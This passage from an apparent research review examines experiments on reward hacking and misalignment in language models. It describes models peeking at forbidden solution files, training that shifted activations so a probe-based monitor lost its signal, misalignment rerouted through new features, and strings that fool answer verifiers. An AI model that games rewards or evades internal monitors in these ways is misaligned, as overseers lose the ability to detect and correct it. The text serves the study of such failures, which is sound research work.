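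The researchers wanted to use the model's activations to discourage peeking. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads one direction in activation space, on layer 19 of the original model. It learned to distinguish forbidden file calls from permitted ones at the marker that opens a tool call. During reinforcement learning, they took the highest probe score in each run, standardised it within a group of 32 runs, and subtracted up to 0.4 times the result from the reward. With the full 0.4 multiplier, a peeking run that earned 1 but scored two standard deviations above the group's mean would receive 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2. An honest run that earned 0.9 after two attempts and scored half a standard deviation below the mean would receive 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.1.

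Peeking almost disappeared within about ten updates, and the model went on to solve 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. A penalty based on a random direction had no such effect. The reduction in peeking also carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file. The original model peeked at the file in 30% of runs, the ordinarily trained model in 99%, and the penalised models in at most 0.4%.

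The researchers then ran held-out transcripts from the original model through the penalised checkpoints to test how well the probe still separated forbidden calls from permitted ones. A score of 0.5 is chance level.

| How training used the score | Original probe | New probe trained on the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.98 | – |
| Only as part of the reward | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
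| Also adjusted the activations to lower the score | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |

When the score is used only as part of the reward, training can lower it by making peeking runs less likely. If training can also adjust the activations, it can move them away from the direction the probe measures, which lowers a run's score without changing what happens in the run. This seems to have happened in the last row. The information was still in the activations, since new probes could detect it at every checkpoint tested.

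Latent scaling, which also measures activations along an old direction, could fail in the same way if developers had trained the corrected model against an internal monitor.

### Why a readable distinction does not prove a disposition

The new probes' success doesn't show that the penalised models still had a hidden inclination to peek, because the transcripts came from the original model. The penalised models were only processing text in which another model had decided to open a forbidden file. Even a model that obeys an instruction not to open forbidden files has to distinguish them from permitted ones.

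Suppose the activation along one direction is 4 before a forbidden call and 0 before a permitted one, in both a hacking model and an honest one. A probe with a cut-off of 2 will be right every time in both. Later layers may turn the 4 into a high probability of opening target.txt in the hacking model, and of choosing another file in the honest one. The probe's output depends only on the activation, so it cannot be used to distinguish the two models.

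Fel and colleagues make a similar distinction between what a model represents and what its answers rely on. A model may need to recognise a harmful request to refuse it. To look for a remaining disposition, researchers would have to examine the penalised model's own runs just before it chose a file, then steer it along the new probe's direction. If it then peeked more readily than the original model did under the same steering, that would be some evidence of an inclination that its normal behaviour did not reveal.

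The experiment therefore rules out one kind of removal, in which the model loses the ability to represent forbidden calls, but it does not establish suppression. It also did not correct a model that had already learned to hack, because the penalty applied from the first update and the penalised and fully hacking models came from separate runs. The chess result is behavioural evidence against a strong remaining tendency to peek, at least on that task.

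A second experiment in the same paper shows why a change of direction is hard to interpret. The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with a reward for avoiding harmful answers, using a frozen copy of the original model to score them. After training, the direction from the average safe answer to the average harmful one had turned by about 50 degrees (a cosine of 0.64), but the original probe still scored a harmful answer above a safe one 84% of the time, down from 87% before training. A crosscoder latent whose two directions had a cosine of 0.64 might therefore look substantially changed even though an old detector for the same concept still worked.

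### Misalignment that returned by another route

The best evidence for rerouting comes from an attempt to prevent misalignment. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (February 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad financial advice without becoming malicious on other questions. They first used an SAE at layer 20 of 32 to compare the original model with a misaligned version. They used steering to identify 20 latents that could cause misalignment in the original or reduce it in the misaligned version.

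They then started again from the original model and added a penalty to its training:

penalty = λ × average over tokens of Σₖ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)²

Here zₖ is a latent's strength in the model being trained, and zₖ⁰ is its strength in a frozen copy of the original. A latent that rises from 2 to 5 on a token adds 3² = 9 to the sum, while one that falls from 2 to 1 adds nothing. For latents that misalignment weakens, the subtraction is reversed, so the penalty applies only to falls.

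After one pass through the data, 40% of the unpenalised model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. This fell to 21% with λ at 1,000 and to 2.8% with λ at 100,000, although 12% of the answers at the higher setting were incoherent. The model still learned to give the bad financial advice, as intended.

With longer training, the misalignment gradually returned, even though the penalty continued to hold down the chosen latents. One model had a rate of about 32% after two passes with λ at 3,000. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations:

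- The latents might have changed meaning during training. The SAE continued to reconstruct layer 20 well, which counts weakly against this.
- The layers after layer 20, where the penalty had no direct effect, might have learned to produce the misalignment by themselves. But it still returned when the researchers froze those layers.
- The earlier layers might have found other features at layer 20 that did the same job.

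To locate the signal, the researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another while both process the same text. Each time the misaligned model generated a token, they replaced its activation at layer 20 with the original model's. Misaligned answers fell from about 32% to 0%, none became incoherent, and only 2% were refusals. The later layers were unchanged, so they could not produce the misalignment without some signal from layer 20 or earlier. When the researchers patched only the prompt's tokens, one layer at a time, patching layers before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than patching layer 20 or later ones.

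When the researchers searched the newly misaligned model for important latents, they found others at layer 20 that could affect misalignment. Penalising both the old and the new latents kept misalignment lower during long training. This is consistent with the model rerouting misalignment through new features, but penalising more latents had generally worked better in their other experiments. Penalising a similar number of unrelated latents alongside the old ones would have been a useful control.

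The patching result also does not rule out that the 20 chosen latents became active again on unrelated questions, because copying the whole activation restores every feature, including these latents, to its original strength. The penalty applied only to the financial answers used in training, so the latents could have stayed low only there. Measuring them directly on the test questions would show whether the misalignment returned through them or bypassed them.

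This experiment compares an original model with one trained under a constraint, so it resembles a patch less than OpenAI's experiment does. It still shows one way an internal comparison could go wrong. Someone who checked only the 20 known latents, and only on the training text, would have concluded that the misalignment was under control.

### A crosscoder comparison of alignment algorithms

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (June 2026), Sinha, Garg and colleagues applied crosscoders to general alignment training. They trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with each of six algorithms that teach a model to favour answers people prefer, then compared each result with its starting model. None of the models had learned to exploit a reward.

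According to the paper, all six algorithms kept most of the starting model's features but altered them differently. DPO, which learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, rotated many shared latents, while ORPO, a related method, weakened them. At face value, this suggests that training reuses and suppresses features rather than removing them, but the paper's method of classifying latents makes the result hard to trust.

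It scores each latent by the aligned model's share of the two directions' total length, so 0.5 means both directions are equally long. In 17 of the 18 comparisons, it classes every latent above 0.5 as "aligned-only". Those below 0.4 are "base-only". The examples below show how these cut-offs differ from those of Minder and colleagues.

| Length in starting model | Length in aligned model | Aligned model's share | Class in the paper | Class under the earlier cut-offs |
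|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.502 | Aligned-only | Shared |
| 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.398 | Base-only | None |
| 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.048 | Base-only | Exclusive to starting model |

A latent would count as "aligned-only" if its direction were 1% longer in the aligned model, and as lost if it kept two thirds of its length. If the lengths differed only by small random amounts, about half of all latents would count as "aligned-only".

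Sinha and colleagues intended to take the boundaries from the data by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the scores. But boundaries of exactly 0.4 and 0.5 recur so often that they look more like defaults than gaps between groups. In the same 17 comparisons, the lower cut-off within the shared class is also higher than the upper one. This suggests that the scores did not form clearly separate groups of exclusive and shared latents.

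The crosscoders have other problems. Their loss includes an L1 term, which can cause complete shrinkage, and the paper does not report using latent scaling to detect it. By the end of training, between 94% and 97% of the latents were dead. Four of the six Llama crosscoders also did not meet the paper's requirement that they explain more than 75% of the variance in each model. Two missed it narrowly, but the other two explained only 71% and 69% of the starting model's variance.

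The lowest figure was for ORPO, which had badly damaged the Llama model. The model's average score on a general chat test fell from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10, so the weakened features may reflect lost competence rather than anything specific to alignment. The crosscoders were also trained only on activations from the last token of each prompt, averaged over three layers. For a reward-hacking model, this would leave out everything the model does after it starts work, including the point where it starts to edit a test.

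The paper shows that researchers can run the same crosscoder comparison across many pairs of checkpoints. But we cannot tell from its "base-only" and "aligned-only" counts which features the training removed or added.

### Reward-hacking checkpoints that researchers could compare

Epifano also trained a reward-hacking version of Qwen2.5-14B by fine-tuning it on 605 demonstrations of hacking mixed with an equal number of harmless examples. A language model then graded the fine-tuned model's answers to 150 new tasks that could be gamed, on a scale from 0 (no hacking) to 100. The fine-tuned model scored 63.5, compared with 20.9 for the base model.

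Epifano then repeated the fine-tuning with edited data. Deleting 151 of the hacking demonstrations lowered the score by only 0.2 points. Replacing the same 151 with honest answers to the same tasks lowered it to about 42, which was 21.0 points lower than with deletion. The 21.0-point difference is roughly half of what the hacking demonstrations had added to the score. It is an imprecise estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.9 to 34.0 points, because each condition had three training runs.

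This evidence is purely behavioural, and it does not favour any one of removal, suppression or rerouting over the others. Epifano changed the data before training, so the version trained with honest answers was never the full hacking model. A crosscoder trained on the two would compare a model that learned to hack strongly with one that learned to hack less strongly. It could help researchers find features related to hacking, but it could not show what a correction does to those features.

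The hacking checkpoint could provide half of the missing comparison. Epifano has promised to release the trained adapters on publication. Researchers could then train the hacking adapter further on honest answers, as Epifano did with the medical model, and save the result as the patched checkpoint. At 16 examples per step, as in the medical experiment, one pass through 605 honest answers would take only 38 steps. The base model would be the starting checkpoint, and an equally long run on general chat would be the control. The main weakness is that this model learned to hack by imitating examples, without a reward.

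*Wrong the Same Way* (November 2026) offers checkpoints trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers contaminated a base model with strings that fool a verifier, the program that marks the model's answers. One string worked on every prompt, and the others worked on one prompt each. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning from the same contaminated checkpoint with each of two patched verifiers. One rejected the universal string, and the other rejected all the prompt-specific ones. The two patches blocked the same number of wrong answers that the unpatched verifier would have accepted.

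Blocking the universal string could be far more effective than the other patch, although the two looked equally good in advance and the model earned at least 97.3% of the possible verifier reward under both. At the higher of two learning rates, the paper attributes 32 points of the gap between the patches to learning shared across prompts, with a confidence interval from 16 to 48. At the lower rate, shared learning accounted for only 2 points and could have contributed nothing.

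These results are also behavioural, but researchers could compare the checkpoints internally by running the same prompts through the contaminated checkpoint and its successor under each patch. If the model represents the universal string with one feature and the others with many, a crosscoder might detect the loss of the universal string's feature much more easily than the loss of the others' features.
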